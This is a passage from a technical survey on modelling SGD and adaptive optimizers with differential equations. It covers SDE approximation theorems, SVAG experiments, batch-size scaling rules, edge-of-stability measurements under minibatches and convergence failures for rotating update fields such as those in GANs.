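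Other results bound probabilities. Ljung bounds the chance that the iterates leave a narrow tube around a stable solution of the ODE, and the bound shrinks as the remaining step sizes get smaller. Karmakar gives a lower bound on the chance that a run already in an attractor's basin converges to the attractor, and uses this to estimate the number of samples needed. *Occupation Measures in the ODE Method* (2026) obtains finite-time rates for where the iterates spend their time, without tracking their path.

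One can also leave the ODE out of the final proof. For convex losses, Fontaine and colleagues first analyse a continuous model and then repeat the argument for SGD itself. They prove that with step sizes proportional to 1/√k, the expected loss is within order 1/√k of its minimum after k steps, even though the squares of these step sizes have an infinite sum. This guarantee does not cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

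With a constant step size η, the long-run limit is a distribution instead of a point, and an ODE has no term for that spread. *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) proves, for a class of update rules with a single solution, that the steady state approaches the solution only as η goes to zero, and that its distance from the solution is small compared with √η log(1/η).

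## Constant steps: modelling minibatch noise with an SDE

With a constant step size, sampling noise keeps entering the parameters, so a model of the run needs a noise term as well as a velocity. The usual choice is a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dX = b(X) dt + s(X) dW

The vector b, called the drift, is the average velocity. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Its change over a time t has mean zero and variance t in every coordinate, and is independent of earlier changes. The matrix s sets the size and direction of the noise.

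### Matching one step

An SGD step moves the parameters by −ηgₖ. This move has mean −η∇L and covariance η²Σ, where Σ(θ) is the covariance matrix of the minibatch gradient at θ. Over a time η, the SDE makes a move with mean of about ηb and covariance of about ηssᵀ. The two agree if b = −∇L and ssᵀ = ηΣ, which gives the standard model of SGD:

dX = −∇L(X) dt + (ηΣ(X))^(1/2) dW

The exponent denotes a matrix square root. The step size stays in the equation because smaller steps average over more minibatches per unit of time. As η goes to zero, the noise vanishes and gradient flow remains. The same matching works with any update field F in place of −∇L, whether or not F has a potential.

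On the loss λθ²/2 with constant noise variance σ², the SDE settles at a variance of ησ²/(2λ), while SGD settles at ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)). The variance of SGD is about 5% larger than that of the SDE at ηλ = 0.1 and four times as large at ηλ = 1.5. When ηλ exceeds 2, SGD diverges but the SDE still settles. With several parameters and uneven noise, the SDE can also keep circulating in its steady state, even though its drift is a gradient.

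### What the approximation theorem guarantees

Minibatches drive SGD and an independent Brownian motion drives the SDE, so there is no reason for a single run to stay close to a single path. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, compare averages instead. They take a test function g, which assigns a number to each parameter setting, and prove that

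|E g(θₖ) − E g(X(kη))| ≤ Cη for every k up to T/η

The constant C does not depend on η. The result holds for every g that is smooth enough and grows no faster than a polynomial, if the minibatch gradients change at a limited rate and the full loss is smooth enough. This is called a weak approximation of order 1. Since g can be any polynomial, the means, variances and higher moments of the two processes approach each other as η shrinks.

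The proof uses hybrid paths that follow SGD for the first j steps and the SDE afterwards. Raising j from 0 to k turns the SDE path into the SGD run one step at a time. Each replaced step shifts the average of g by an amount of order η², and there are at most T/η steps, so the total error is of order η. If the drift also accounts for the finite-step penalty (η/4)‖∇L‖², the total error falls to order η².

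The theorem does not specify how small η has to be. Li, Tai and E do not estimate C, which they note depends on the test function, the time T, the number of parameters and the rate at which the gradients change. *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) describes the step size that the proof needs as unrealistically small.

The time T is also fixed in advance. Li and Wang (2022), in *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent*, prove a version that holds for all time if the full loss is strongly convex, even when the individual minibatch losses are not. For general losses, their approximation holds only up to a time of order log(1/η), so reducing η from one thousandth to one millionth only doubles that time.

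Order 1 is also easy to achieve. Li and Wang point out that any smooth positive definite matrix in place of Σ gives the same order, because the noise shifts averages by order η, which is as large as the error the theorem allows. Perko (2025), in *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement*, reports from earlier work with Ankirchner that even gradient flow, which has no noise, is a weak approximation of order 1. The order-1 theorem alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the SDE to the ODE, but the order-2 theorem does, because it requires the right covariance.

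### Which of three models is closest

Perko adds that the same earlier work shows that an SDE whose noise depends on the parameters is not always better than one with constant noise. In a regression with one parameter, the best model can depend on the batch size.

Suppose a model predicts θx for an input x, and the true output is pure noise with variance 1. Let x² average 1 and x⁴ average 9 (x⁴ would average 3 if x were normally distributed). The gradient of the full loss is then θ, and the gradient on a batch of size B has variance (8θ² + 1)/B. We could model training with gradient flow, with an SDE whose noise variance is fixed at its value at the minimum, 1/B, or with an SDE whose noise variance changes with θ according to the full formula.

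The table gives each model's error, divided by η, in the average of θ² at time 1 when θ starts at 1 and η is small. A positive number means the model's value is too high.

| Batch size | Gradient flow | SDE with constant noise | SDE with varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.62 | −0.41 | 0.14 |
| 8 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The varying-noise SDE is closest at batch size 2, the constant-noise SDE at 8 and gradient flow at 32. Discrete steps shrink θ² slightly faster than all three models predict, which biases their predictions of θ² upward. Leaving out noise biases predictions downward, so at larger batch sizes this partly cancels the finite-step error. Gradient flow is closest at 32 because of this cancellation, not because it describes SGD better. Adding the finite-step penalty to the varying-noise SDE removes its error at this order for every batch size.

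### A test at realistic step sizes

Since the theorem cannot say whether the SDE is accurate for a given network, one has to test it. Direct simulation is expensive, because every small time step needs the full gradient and a covariance matrix with an entry for each pair of parameters. Li, Malladi and Arora avoid this with an algorithm called SVAG (stochastic variance amplified gradient). For a chosen whole number l, each step draws two minibatches, with gradients g and g′, and moves the parameters by −η/l times

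½(1 + √(2l − 1)) g + ½(1 − √(2l − 1)) g′

The two weights add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged. Their squares add up to l, so the covariance becomes lΣ. With l = 5, for example, the weights are 2 and −1. With l = 1, SVAG is the same as SGD. SVAG takes l steps to cover the time of one SGD step, and together they contribute a noise covariance of l · (η/l)² · lΣ = η²Σ, the same as in SGD.

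Li, Malladi and Arora prove that SVAG approaches the SDE as l grows, with an error of at most C/l. Their result holds with the SDE's step size η fixed, whereas the theorem of Li, Tai and E requires η to shrink. If training gives the same results for l = 1 and for large l, the SDE is a good model of SGD at that η.

They trained PreResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, with l ranging from 1 to 32. At batch size 128 and η = 0.8, the validation accuracy followed nearly the same curve for every l. At batch size 1,024 and η = 6.4, the curves for large l settled on a different path from SGD's, so the SDE was not a good model of SGD at that setting.

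Agreement at batch size 128 also held for VGG-16 with and without normalisation layers, and for step sizes that rose and fell during training. But on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, agreement failed for both networks that used group normalisation (which does not mix examples within a batch), and accuracy improved as l grew. These tests mostly compare accuracy, which the theorem does not cover because it is not a smooth function of the parameters. Two runs can also reach the same accuracy with quite different networks.

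A separate experiment tested which features of the noise matter by comparing SGD at batch size 125 with full-batch GD and with GD plus Gaussian noise of the same covariance as the minibatch noise. SGD reached a test accuracy of 89.4%, GD with Gaussian noise 89.3% and plain GD 75.5%. In this experiment, accuracy depended heavily on the covariance of the noise and hardly at all on its exact distribution. All three runs used the same step sizes, starting at 0.8, so plain GD might do better with different ones.

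SVAG's results can be reconciled with the experiment in which Smith and colleagues split each SGD step into smaller steps on the same batch and lost accuracy, because the two procedures change different things. Taking small steps on one batch follows that batch's gradient flow, which removes a penalty on the average squared length of the minibatch gradient. SVAG removes only the part of that penalty that comes from the full gradient, so it changes training much less when most of the minibatch gradient is noise.

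SVAG is a discrete algorithm, so its agreement with SGD at l = 32 shows that two discrete algorithms behave alike. Only the theorem, with its unknown constant, connects this to the SDE. In *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024) name only two earlier papers as having validated an SDE on neural networks, leaving out the SVAG experiments. They simulate their own SDEs for sign-based and Adam-like optimizers directly, using the Euler–Maruyama method, the stochastic version of Euler's method, and computing the full gradient at every step. The simulated loss closely matched that of the real optimizers on a small fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network and a transformer.

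Simulating the SDE for SGD directly only partly avoids the problem. With a time step of η, the Euler–Maruyama method is exactly GD with Gaussian noise, which is another discrete algorithm. Testing the continuous limit requires time steps well below η, and therefore much more computation.

### When the gradient outweighs the noise

Li, Malladi and Arora explain the failure at batch size 1,024 with a condition that one can measure during training. It applies to networks with normalisation layers, in which, as noted earlier, the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector θ and each step lengthens it. Weight decay with coefficient w also shrinks θ by a factor of 1 − ηw at each step, so

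‖θₖ₊₁‖² = (1 − ηw)²‖θₖ‖² + η²‖gₖ‖²

Suppose training reaches a steady state in which the average squared length, R, no longer changes. Let G be the average squared length of the full gradient, and N the total variance of the minibatch gradient. The average of ‖gₖ‖² is then G + N. Since ηw is tiny, shrinkage and growth balance when

2wR = η(G + N) for SGD

2wR = ηN for the SDE

G is missing from the second line because the full gradient lengthens θ only when the steps are finite.

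If the values of R and N in the two steady states agree to within a factor C, then SGD's R is at most C times the SDE's R, and the SDE's N is at most C times SGD's N. For SGD, G + N can therefore be at most C²N. With C² = 2, the value the paper uses, the SDE must fail whenever the gradient G exceeds the noise N. Adding the finite-step penalty to the SDE restores the missing G, so this failure comes from the size of the steps and not from the shape of the noise.

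### The linear scaling rule

The condition also limits the linear scaling rule, which is popular for training on many processors at once. People who follow this rule multiply the step size η by κ when they multiply the batch size by κ. The larger batch divides Σ by κ, so ηΣ and the SDE stay the same. The run covers the same time in 1/κ as many steps.

As κ grows, N falls in proportion to 1/κ, but G does not fall with it, so G eventually overtakes N. Li, Malladi and Arora show that the rule must fail once κ exceeds C²(1 + N/G), where C sets how much the steady state may change, and N and G are measured in the original run. For example, if N were ten times G at batch size 128 and C² were 2, the rule would fail beyond κ = 22, a batch size of 2,816.

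A single run at a small batch size is therefore enough to predict a limit. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the predicted limits were close to the batch sizes at which test error rose noticeably. For PreResNet-32, a batch size of 1,024 was beyond the predicted limit, which agrees with the SVAG test. But C² = 2 was chosen because it worked well across these experiments, so part of this accuracy comes from fitting. When the rule fails in this way, SGD gets worse while the SDE still performs well.

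The linear scaling rule can hold where the SDE fails, so the rule's success doesn't show that the SDE is accurate. Li, Malladi and Arora give an example in which the gradient on each training example is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, wherever the parameters are. A run that follows the rule and uses 1,000 examples moves by −η times the sum of 1,000 such counts, whatever the batch size, so the rule holds exactly. But the sum has a Poisson distribution, while the SDE predicts a Gaussian one, and shrinking the steps according to the rule doesn't remove this difference. SVAG does remove it, because it also makes the noise approach a Gaussian.

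### Noise with heavy tails

The standard SDE assumes that the gradient noise has a finite covariance. In 2019, Simsekli and colleagues reported that the noise in an image classifier looked too heavy-tailed for this assumption. They modelled it with an α-stable distribution, which is normal at α = 2 and has infinite variance when α < 2. The matching continuous model would replace Brownian motion with a Lévy process, which can jump.

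Li, Malladi and Arora argue that the measurement is unreliable. The estimator computes α from the ratio of the typical size of a sum of n noise values to that of a single value, on the assumption that this ratio grows as n to the power 1/α. For independent Gaussian values the ratio is √n, which correctly gives α = 2. But the method pools the noise of different parameters, which may be correlated. If Gaussian values are perfectly correlated, their sum grows as n and the estimator returns α = 1, which wrongly indicates heavy tails.

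In their own image experiments, the measured variance did not grow with the number of samples, as it would if the true variance were infinite. They cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which the variance for BERT, a language model, had not settled after ten million samples, so language models may be different. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, regard the question as open, because it is hard to estimate the moments of such noise from samples.

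Heavy tails matter less for an optimizer that limits the effect of each gradient. SignSGD moves each parameter by exactly η, opposite in sign to its gradient component. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derive an SDE for it in which the drift near a minimum is proportional to the gradient divided by the noise scale. The constant of proportionality is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 for Gaussian noise and √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 for one kind of noise with infinite variance. SignSGD therefore slows down by only about a tenth under noise that would make plain SGD diverge.

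### Sampling without replacement

Brownian motion makes the noise at each moment independent of the past, which corresponds to drawing a fresh minibatch at every step. But training usually makes repeated shuffled passes through a dataset, so from the second epoch onwards it reuses examples that have already shaped the parameters. Perko argues that this makes ordinary Brownian motion an inappropriate source of noise.

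Perko replaces it with what he calls epoched Brownian motion. If the data keep the same order in every epoch, the same random path repeats. If the order changes, the path changes too, but its total over each epoch stays the same because every epoch uses the same examples. This total acts as a constant push away from the minimum of the population loss. For strongly convex losses and suitably decaying steps, Perko proves that his equation converges to a random point displaced by that push. In linear regression, this point has the same mean and covariance as the least-squares fit to the sample, which training on a finite dataset should reach. The equation is heuristic, with no bound on its distance from a discrete run.

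Shuffling the data each epoch instead of drawing minibatches independently may make little difference to test accuracy. Li, Malladi and Arora trained PreResNet-32 with shuffled epochs and with two schemes of independent draws, and all three sampling methods gave similar results at l = 1, 4 and 16. They note that this disagrees with the implicit penalty that Smith and colleagues derived specifically for shuffled data. They suggest this may be because the derivation needs a very small step size and covers only one epoch, while their own runs lasted for hundreds.

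### Adam and the square-root scaling rule

Because Adam and RMSProp rescale each gradient component, noise affects the length of their steps as well as the direction. Malladi and colleagues first consider the case where the noise has standard deviation σ in each component and is much larger than the gradient. The running average of the squared gradient is then close to σ², so RMSProp's step is about −(η/σ)gₖ. If the gradient stays roughly constant for k steps, the parameters move by an average of −(kη/σ)∇L, with a variance of kη² per component.

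A larger batch lowers σ in proportion to 1/√B. To keep both kη/σ and kη² unchanged, η must grow as √B and the number of steps k must fall as 1/B, which is the square-root scaling rule. It also means one step corresponds to a time of η² in the SDE for Adam or RMSProp, compared with η for SGD.

Malladi and colleagues prove that their SDEs are weak approximations with an error of order η², provided that the noise dominates the gradient and is not heavy-tailed. For Adam, the proof excludes an initial period in which Adam's bias corrections change quickly. They also adapt SVAG to Adam, and this version takes l² steps to match one ordinary Adam step. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, runs with l up to 8 gave similar accuracies, gradient sizes and noise variances.

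They tested the scaling rule itself more widely. On CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 changed test accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. In larger experiments, results with small and large batches differed by at most 1.5 points for an ImageNet classifier and 0.5 in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) for language models.

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues object to the assumption that noise dominates, and suggest that it makes the earlier SDEs accurate mainly near minima. Their SDEs include both the squared gradient and the noise variance in the equation for the running average. They report that these SDEs follow Adam and RMSProp more closely. They also propose a different scaling rule for AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. The rule preserves a bound on the final loss and the relative speeds of the parameters and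 running averages, but not the whole SDE.

The table shows the two rules applied to a fourfold increase in batch size. As before, μ and ν are the fractions that the two running averages retain.

| Setting | Original batch | Malladi and colleagues | Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | η | 2η | 2η |
| μ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ν | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Weight decay | w | not covered | 2w |

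With μ = 0.9, the first rule allows at most a tenfold increase, because μ then reaches zero. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues see no theoretical reason to prefer either rule, but their tests on a 160-million-parameter language model suggest that their own may work better in practice.

The SDEs also predict how noise affects the final loss. On a quadratic loss, SGD settles at an excess loss proportional to ησ². Adam's effective step size near the minimum is about η/σ, so its excess loss is proportional to ησ. Doubling σ quadruples the excess loss for SGD but only doubles it for Adam. For AdamW, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues find that the excess loss stays bounded however large the noise becomes, and their experiments on a quadratic loss agree. The result assumes that the minimum is at zero, the point toward which weight decay pulls the parameters. If the minimum were elsewhere, strong noise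 would weaken the gradient's pull, and weight decay would draw the parameters away from the minimum.

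## Models that keep both large steps and minibatch noise

Ordinary training combines large steps with small batches, so a model of it needs to include both minibatch noise and the instability at a curvature of 2/η. The standard SDE includes only the noise, and the original central flows include only the instability.

### Following the mean and the spread together

In *Stochastic learning flow* (November 2026), Schmid and Murray imagine training many copies of a network from the same starting point, each on its own random minibatches. The copies form a cloud in parameter space. The model tracks the cloud's centre, m, and its covariance matrix, C, which records how far the copies have spread in each direction.

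Write Hⱼ for the Hessian of the loss on batch j, H for its average over batches, and Σ for the covariance of the minibatch gradient, all evaluated at m. The two equations are

Dm = −∇L − ½∇⟨H, C⟩

DC = −(HC + CH) + η E[HⱼCHⱼ] + ηΣ + (η/2)(Q + Qᵀ)

Here D stands for d/dt + (η/2) d²/dt², which approximates the change over one training step divided by η.

In the equation for m, the centre descends the loss plus a curvature penalty, ½⟨H, C⟩. This penalty is the extra loss the copies have on average because they are spread around m. Central flow has the same penalty, but here C has its own equation.

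In that equation, −(HC + CH) pulls the copies together where the loss curves upwards and drives them apart where it curves downwards, while ηΣ adds noise. The standard SDE contains both effects. The term η E[HⱼCHⱼ] comes from the finite step. Q is the covariance between a batch's gradient and the gradient of ⟨Hⱼ, C⟩, so it involves third derivatives of the loss.

A quadratic loss with curvature λ and constant gradient noise of variance σ² shows what the finite-step term does. One SGD step multiplies a copy's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ and adds noise, so the variance C becomes (1 − ηλ)²C + η²σ². Subtracting C and dividing by η gives

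DC = −2λC + ηλ²C + ησ²

The middle term is the one-dimensional form of ηHCH. With this term included, the variance changes at the rate λ(ηλ − 2)C, apart from the noise, so existing variance grows once λ exceeds 2/η. Without the term, it would shrink for every positive λ. At η = 0.01 and λ = 210, for example, one step of GD multiplies the variance by 1.21. This equation gives nearly the same factor, while the standard SDE gives 0.015.

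The threshold is exact on a quadratic, but the speed of growth or decay is not, because D only approximates a finite difference. At ηλ = 1, GD removes all the variance in one step, whereas the equation takes several steps and briefly makes the variance negative.

With full batches, the two equations have a stationary point where the sharpness is 2/η and the variance matches the central flow's σ², up to a correction of order η. The central flow imposes this balance, whereas in these equations it arises because the variance grows until it stops the sharpness from rising.

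### Why variation between batches lowers the threshold

Suppose η = 0.01, so that 2/η is 200, and each batch has a curvature of either 110 or 270 with equal probability. The average curvature is 190. If every batch had that curvature, each step would multiply the squared distance from the minimum by 0.81. With the two kinds of batch, each step multiplies it by either 0.01 or 2.89, for an average of 1.45. The variance therefore grows even though the average curvature is below 2/η.

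More generally, if the curvature on single examples has variance κλ², the curvature on batches of size B has variance κλ²/B. The variance of the parameters then becomes unstable at

λ = 2 / (η(1 + κ/B))

With κ = 1 and η = 0.01, the threshold is 160 for batches of 4 and 197 for batches of 64. Schmid and Murray tested the formula on a network with 545 parameters. They displaced copies of the network slightly along the sharpest direction, gave each copy one SGD step and checked whether the displacement grew. The formula reproduced the fall in the threshold at small batch sizes, and including the effect of Q changed the prediction by less than 1%.

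This threshold applies to the average over many runs. In the example, a run that draws one batch of each kind multiplies its distance from the minimum by 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17, so most runs move towards it. The variance grows because a few runs draw long streaks of high-curvature batches. A typical run can therefore remain stable above the variance threshold, and Schmid and Murray do not determine where training settles between the two limits.

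Those rare runs are also a problem for the model, because Schmid and Murray close its equations by treating the cloud as approximately Gaussian and ignoring its skewness and heavy tails.

### Tests on small networks

Schmid and Murray first trained 800 copies of a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, eight parameters in all. At large step sizes and small batch sizes, their equations predicted the average loss curve and the direction of the average update much better than gradient flow did. When averaging the loss, they left out the 1% of runs with the highest loss at each time.

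The network learned the two components of its task one after the other, passing near saddle points. The copies spread apart near each saddle and then came back together. The model predicted when the copies would spread and come back together, but it overestimated the peak variance. This overestimate grew as smaller batches made the distribution more skewed.

The other test used a network with 24 hidden units and 4,753 parameters, trained to distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST. Schmid and Murray started 256 copies from the same partly trained network and followed them for 200 steps. The model predicted the average parameters to within the sampling error of 256 runs. Setting C to zero raised the error by 4% to 13%, depending on the batch size. At low and moderate noise, the model also predicted the total variance to within 10%, across a hundredfold range of variances.

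The predictions failed at smaller batch sizes as the losses of the copies developed heavy tails. With batches of 32, some ensembles diverged within 50 steps.

These two experiments compare the full model with versions that leave out the covariance, not with the standard SDE. So they show that the covariance matters, but they don't isolate the contribution of the finite-step term.

The tested networks are tiny, and Schmid and Murray say it is not yet known whether the model works beyond a few thousand parameters. For 4,753 parameters, C has about 23 million entries. Production language models can have a trillion parameters, and a full covariance matrix for one that size would have 10²⁴ entries.

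### Exact loss equations in high dimensions

For linear regression with many parameters, one can predict the loss without storing a covariance matrix. Let R be the average loss over the data distribution and λᵢ the curvature along eigenvector i. For suitably regular data, the minibatch gradient has a variance of about 2Rλᵢ/B along that eigenvector. Each step multiplies the existing squared error there by (1 − ηλᵢ)² and adds noise in proportion to the current loss. Adding up all the directions gives

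Rₖ = Fₖ + Σₗ K(k − 1 − l) Rₗ, with K(n) = (η²/B) Σᵢ λᵢ²(1 − ηλᵢ)²ⁿ

where l runs over the earlier steps. Fₖ is the loss that full-batch GD would have at step k, and K(n) measures how much noise survives n steps after it entered. The equation is deterministic because random fluctuations in many directions average out.

*Stochastic learning flow* cites exact equations of this type for linear and generalized linear models (which apply a fixed nonlinear function to a linear score). These equations hold at finite step and batch sizes, but they depend on the quadratic structure of the loss, so they do not apply to deep networks.

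The equation shows that SGD can become unstable long before any single curvature reaches 2/η. The loss stays bounded only if the values of K sum to less than 1, which requires

(η/B) Σᵢ λᵢ/(2 − ηλᵢ) < 1

With 1,000 directions of curvature 1 and batches of 10, the largest stable step size for SGD is about 0.02, compared with 2 for full-batch GD. Noise in each direction raises the loss, which increases the noise in every other direction. A model that includes only the sharpest direction leaves out this feedback.

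The standard SDE works well in this example if its noise also grows with the loss. Its limit is 0.0200, close to SGD's 0.0198, because ηλ is tiny in every direction. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien note that SGD on least squares converges to an SDE of this kind, known as homogenized SGD, when the step size is scaled suitably to the dimension.

### The Hessian-aware SDE

In *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) wanted an SDE that leaves saddles and sharp minima when SGD does. They show that earlier SDEs fail to do this even on quadratics. For example, in a direction with curvature −1 and with a step size of 2.1, SGD multiplies the displacement θ from the saddle by 3.1 at every step, but the SDE with the finite-step penalty (η/4)‖∇L‖² has a drift of −0.05θ, which pulls the parameters back to the saddle.

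Their equation puts the Hessian into both the drift and the noise. On a quadratic with ηλ below 1, matching SGD requires the decay rate of the principal flow, −log(1 − ηλ)/η. It also requires multiplying the SDE's usual noise variance by

−2 log(1 − ηλ) / (ηλ(2 − ηλ))

At ηλ = 0.5 this factor is 1.85. The SDE needs more noise than SGD because its drift removes part of the noise before the step ends.

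For larger steps, Li, Shen and colleagues let the parameters take complex values, as in the principal flow. They prove that the resulting SDE reproduces the distribution of SGD exactly on quadratics if the Hessian and the noise covariance share eigenvectors, or if the step is small. They also prove that no linear SDE can match SGD in every case.

On convex losses, quadratic or not, the error is of order η² for all time. If β bounds the curvature, the corresponding errors are of order ηβ for the standard SDE and η²β² for the SDE with the finite-step penalty, so the improvement is largest where the curvature is high.

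### Where sharpness settles under minibatches

Measurements on trained networks confirm that minibatches change the edge of stability. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value under SGD, and that small batches lead to lower sharpness.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that does settle at 2/η. They call it Batch Sharpness:

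E[gⱼᵀHⱼgⱼ] / E[‖gⱼ‖²]

where gⱼ is the gradient on batch j. It measures the curvature of each batch's own loss along the step that SGD takes on that batch. To second order, the step changes the batch's loss by −η‖gⱼ‖² + (η²/2)gⱼᵀHⱼgⱼ. The average change is zero when Batch Sharpness equals 2/η, and above that value a step on average raises the loss of the batch that produced it.

In fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size. The sharpness of the full loss levelled off below that value, especially with small batches.

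A plateau at 2/η does not by itself prove that curvature limits training. Andreyev and Beneventano show that a similar ratio, with the full Hessian in the numerator and the squared full gradient in the denominator, stays near 2/η whenever SGD oscillates, even in a very flat valley. Changing the settings during a run gives stronger evidence. Once Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, a larger step size or a smaller batch made the loss spike, and Batch Sharpness then returned to the threshold. The full sharpness was below 2/η before and after the change, so it cannot explain the spike.

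Andreyev and Beneventano also compared SGD with noisy versions of full-batch GD. Giving the training examples random Gaussian weights held the sharpness well below 2/η, but adding independent Gaussian noise did not, whether the noise was equal in all directions or matched to SGD's variance for each parameter. They conclude that standard SDEs cannot describe where SGD settles because these SDEs ignore how the Hessian varies between batches.

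That conclusion seems too strong. Random Gaussian weights also add Gaussian noise to the gradient, but its covariance changes with the parameters in the same way as SGD's. An SDE whose noise covariance is Σ(θ) therefore does contain information about batch curvature, as Schmid and Murray point out. It still lacks the deterministic finite-step term, which supplies the threshold at 2/η.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the lower sharpness through self-stabilization. An oscillation has to reach a certain average size to stop the sharpness from rising. Minibatch noise supplies part of that oscillation, so the sharpness can settle where the oscillation would otherwise die out. If a is the rate at which gradient flow would raise the sharpness S, and s² is the noise variance along the top eigenvector, the predicted gap below 2/η is approximately

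ηs²‖∇S‖² / (4a)

For a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with 2/η = 200, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with full batches and at 190.8 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, the corresponding values were 202 and 131.

The formula predicts that doubling the batch size halves the gap, but in the fully connected network doubling it shrank the gap by a factor of about 2.4. The predicted gap depends heavily on the measured value of a, so Liao and colleagues rescaled their prediction to match the gap at batch size 50 and tested only how the gap changed with batch size. Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law across their own settings. The formula also keeps the threshold at 2/η and follows only one direction, so it omits the effect of uneven batch curvature and the feedback between directions.

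Momentum increases the effect of batch size on sharpness. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that Batch Sharpness settles near 2(1 − μ)/η with small batches and near 2(1 + μ)/η with large ones, where μ is the momentum. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.005, these levels are 40 and 760. Momentum therefore steers small-batch training towards flatter regions but lets large-batch training enter sharper ones.

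With small batches, plain SGD with step size η/(1 − μ) reaches about the same sharpness as momentum SGD, but the two runs follow different paths. All of these measurements come from small image classifiers, mostly trained with squared error.

### Loss curves of language models

Tests at larger scales check predictions of the loss only, not of the parameter path. These predictions usually use constants fitted to earlier runs, and they come from SDE models without the threshold at 2/η.

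Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, predicted how changing the step-size schedule alters a transformer's loss. The SDE's noise adds about ¼η tr Σ to a quadratic loss, where η is the step size and tr Σ is the total gradient variance. Two runs that have covered the same flow time should therefore differ in loss by about a quarter of the difference in η times tr Σ.

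Qiu and colleagues replaced the quarter with a fitted constant, and a single value, 0.21, worked well across schedules, training lengths and models with about 10 to 80 million parameters. The models were trained with Adam on next-token prediction for images, so Σ includes Adam's rescaling of the gradient. The prediction requires the gradient noise under the new schedule as well as a reference loss curve. They also left out a smaller term from the theory, and restoring it made the fit worse in some other networks.

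Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, applied an SDE-based formula to language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. They measure time t by the sum of the step sizes so far. Apart from constant factors, the loss above its irreducible minimum is

A + e(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − z) [e(z) + σ²] (η/B)(z) dz

A is the error due to the model's limited size, e(t) is the part of the error that noiseless training would not yet have removed by time t, and σ² is the noise in the training labels. The integral adds up the minibatch noise from earlier times z, and K describes how quickly the effect of that noise fades. This is a continuous version of the high-dimensional regression equation.

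Li, Chen and colleagues prove the formula for linear regression in which the curvatures follow a power law. In that setting, training is more efficient with a schedule that holds the step size constant for most of the run and lowers it near the end than with steady exponential decay. For language models, they keep the form of the formula and fit its constants, so a good fit supports using the formula for forecasting but does not show that the SDE describes the model's parameters.

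Two papers test whether such fits transfer to new settings. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) replaces the nominal step size in the formula with an effective one. The constants came from four runs that used various methods of controlling the size of the weights, and the formula then transferred to runs that used another method, Hyperball. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) uses a 300-million-parameter language model to test predictions for schedules outside the fit. The model's loss curves coincide when plotted against the accumulated step size. The tests rely on the loss curve alone because, according to the paper, it is technically impossible to study the theory's separate components quantitatively inside a trained language model.

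## Convergence without a loss function to descend

If the update field F has no potential, a differential equation can describe the run accurately without establishing whether training will converge. The planar field (−ax − by, bx − ay) can be solved exactly, both as a flow and as a sequence of steps.

### A field that rotates

Write the position as a complex number z = x + iy. The field is then (−a + ib)z, so the flow from z₀ is

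z(t) = z₀ exp(−at) exp(ibt)

The distance to the origin shrinks as exp(−at), while the angle grows at rate b. For positive a the flow spirals inward, and for a = 0 it circles at a constant distance. The rotation b does not affect how fast the flow approaches the origin.

It has a large effect on discrete steps. One step multiplies z by 1 − ηa + iηb, and so multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − ηa)² + η²b² = 1 − 2ηa + η²(a² + b²)

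This factor is below 1 only if η < 2a/(a² + b²); without rotation, the limit is 2/a. Each step follows the tangent to the spiral and so ends outside it, and the inward pull must offset this.

The table shows the effect for a = 1. The flow cuts the distance tenfold in 2.3 units of time in every row.

| Rotation b | Largest stable η | Steps to cut the distance tenfold, at the best η |
|---|---|---|
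| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.0198 | 463 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 46,000 |

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, prove that the same limit applies near a zero of any smooth field, for every eigenvalue −a ± ib of the Jacobian. In generative adversarial networks (GANs), where two networks train against each other, they found many eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis, where a is tiny compared with b.

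When a = 0, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η²b², so the steps spiral outward for every η. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves the same result for a GAN with one parameter per network. The GAN's flow stays on a circle around the solution, but every simultaneous step of the two networks moves them further from it.

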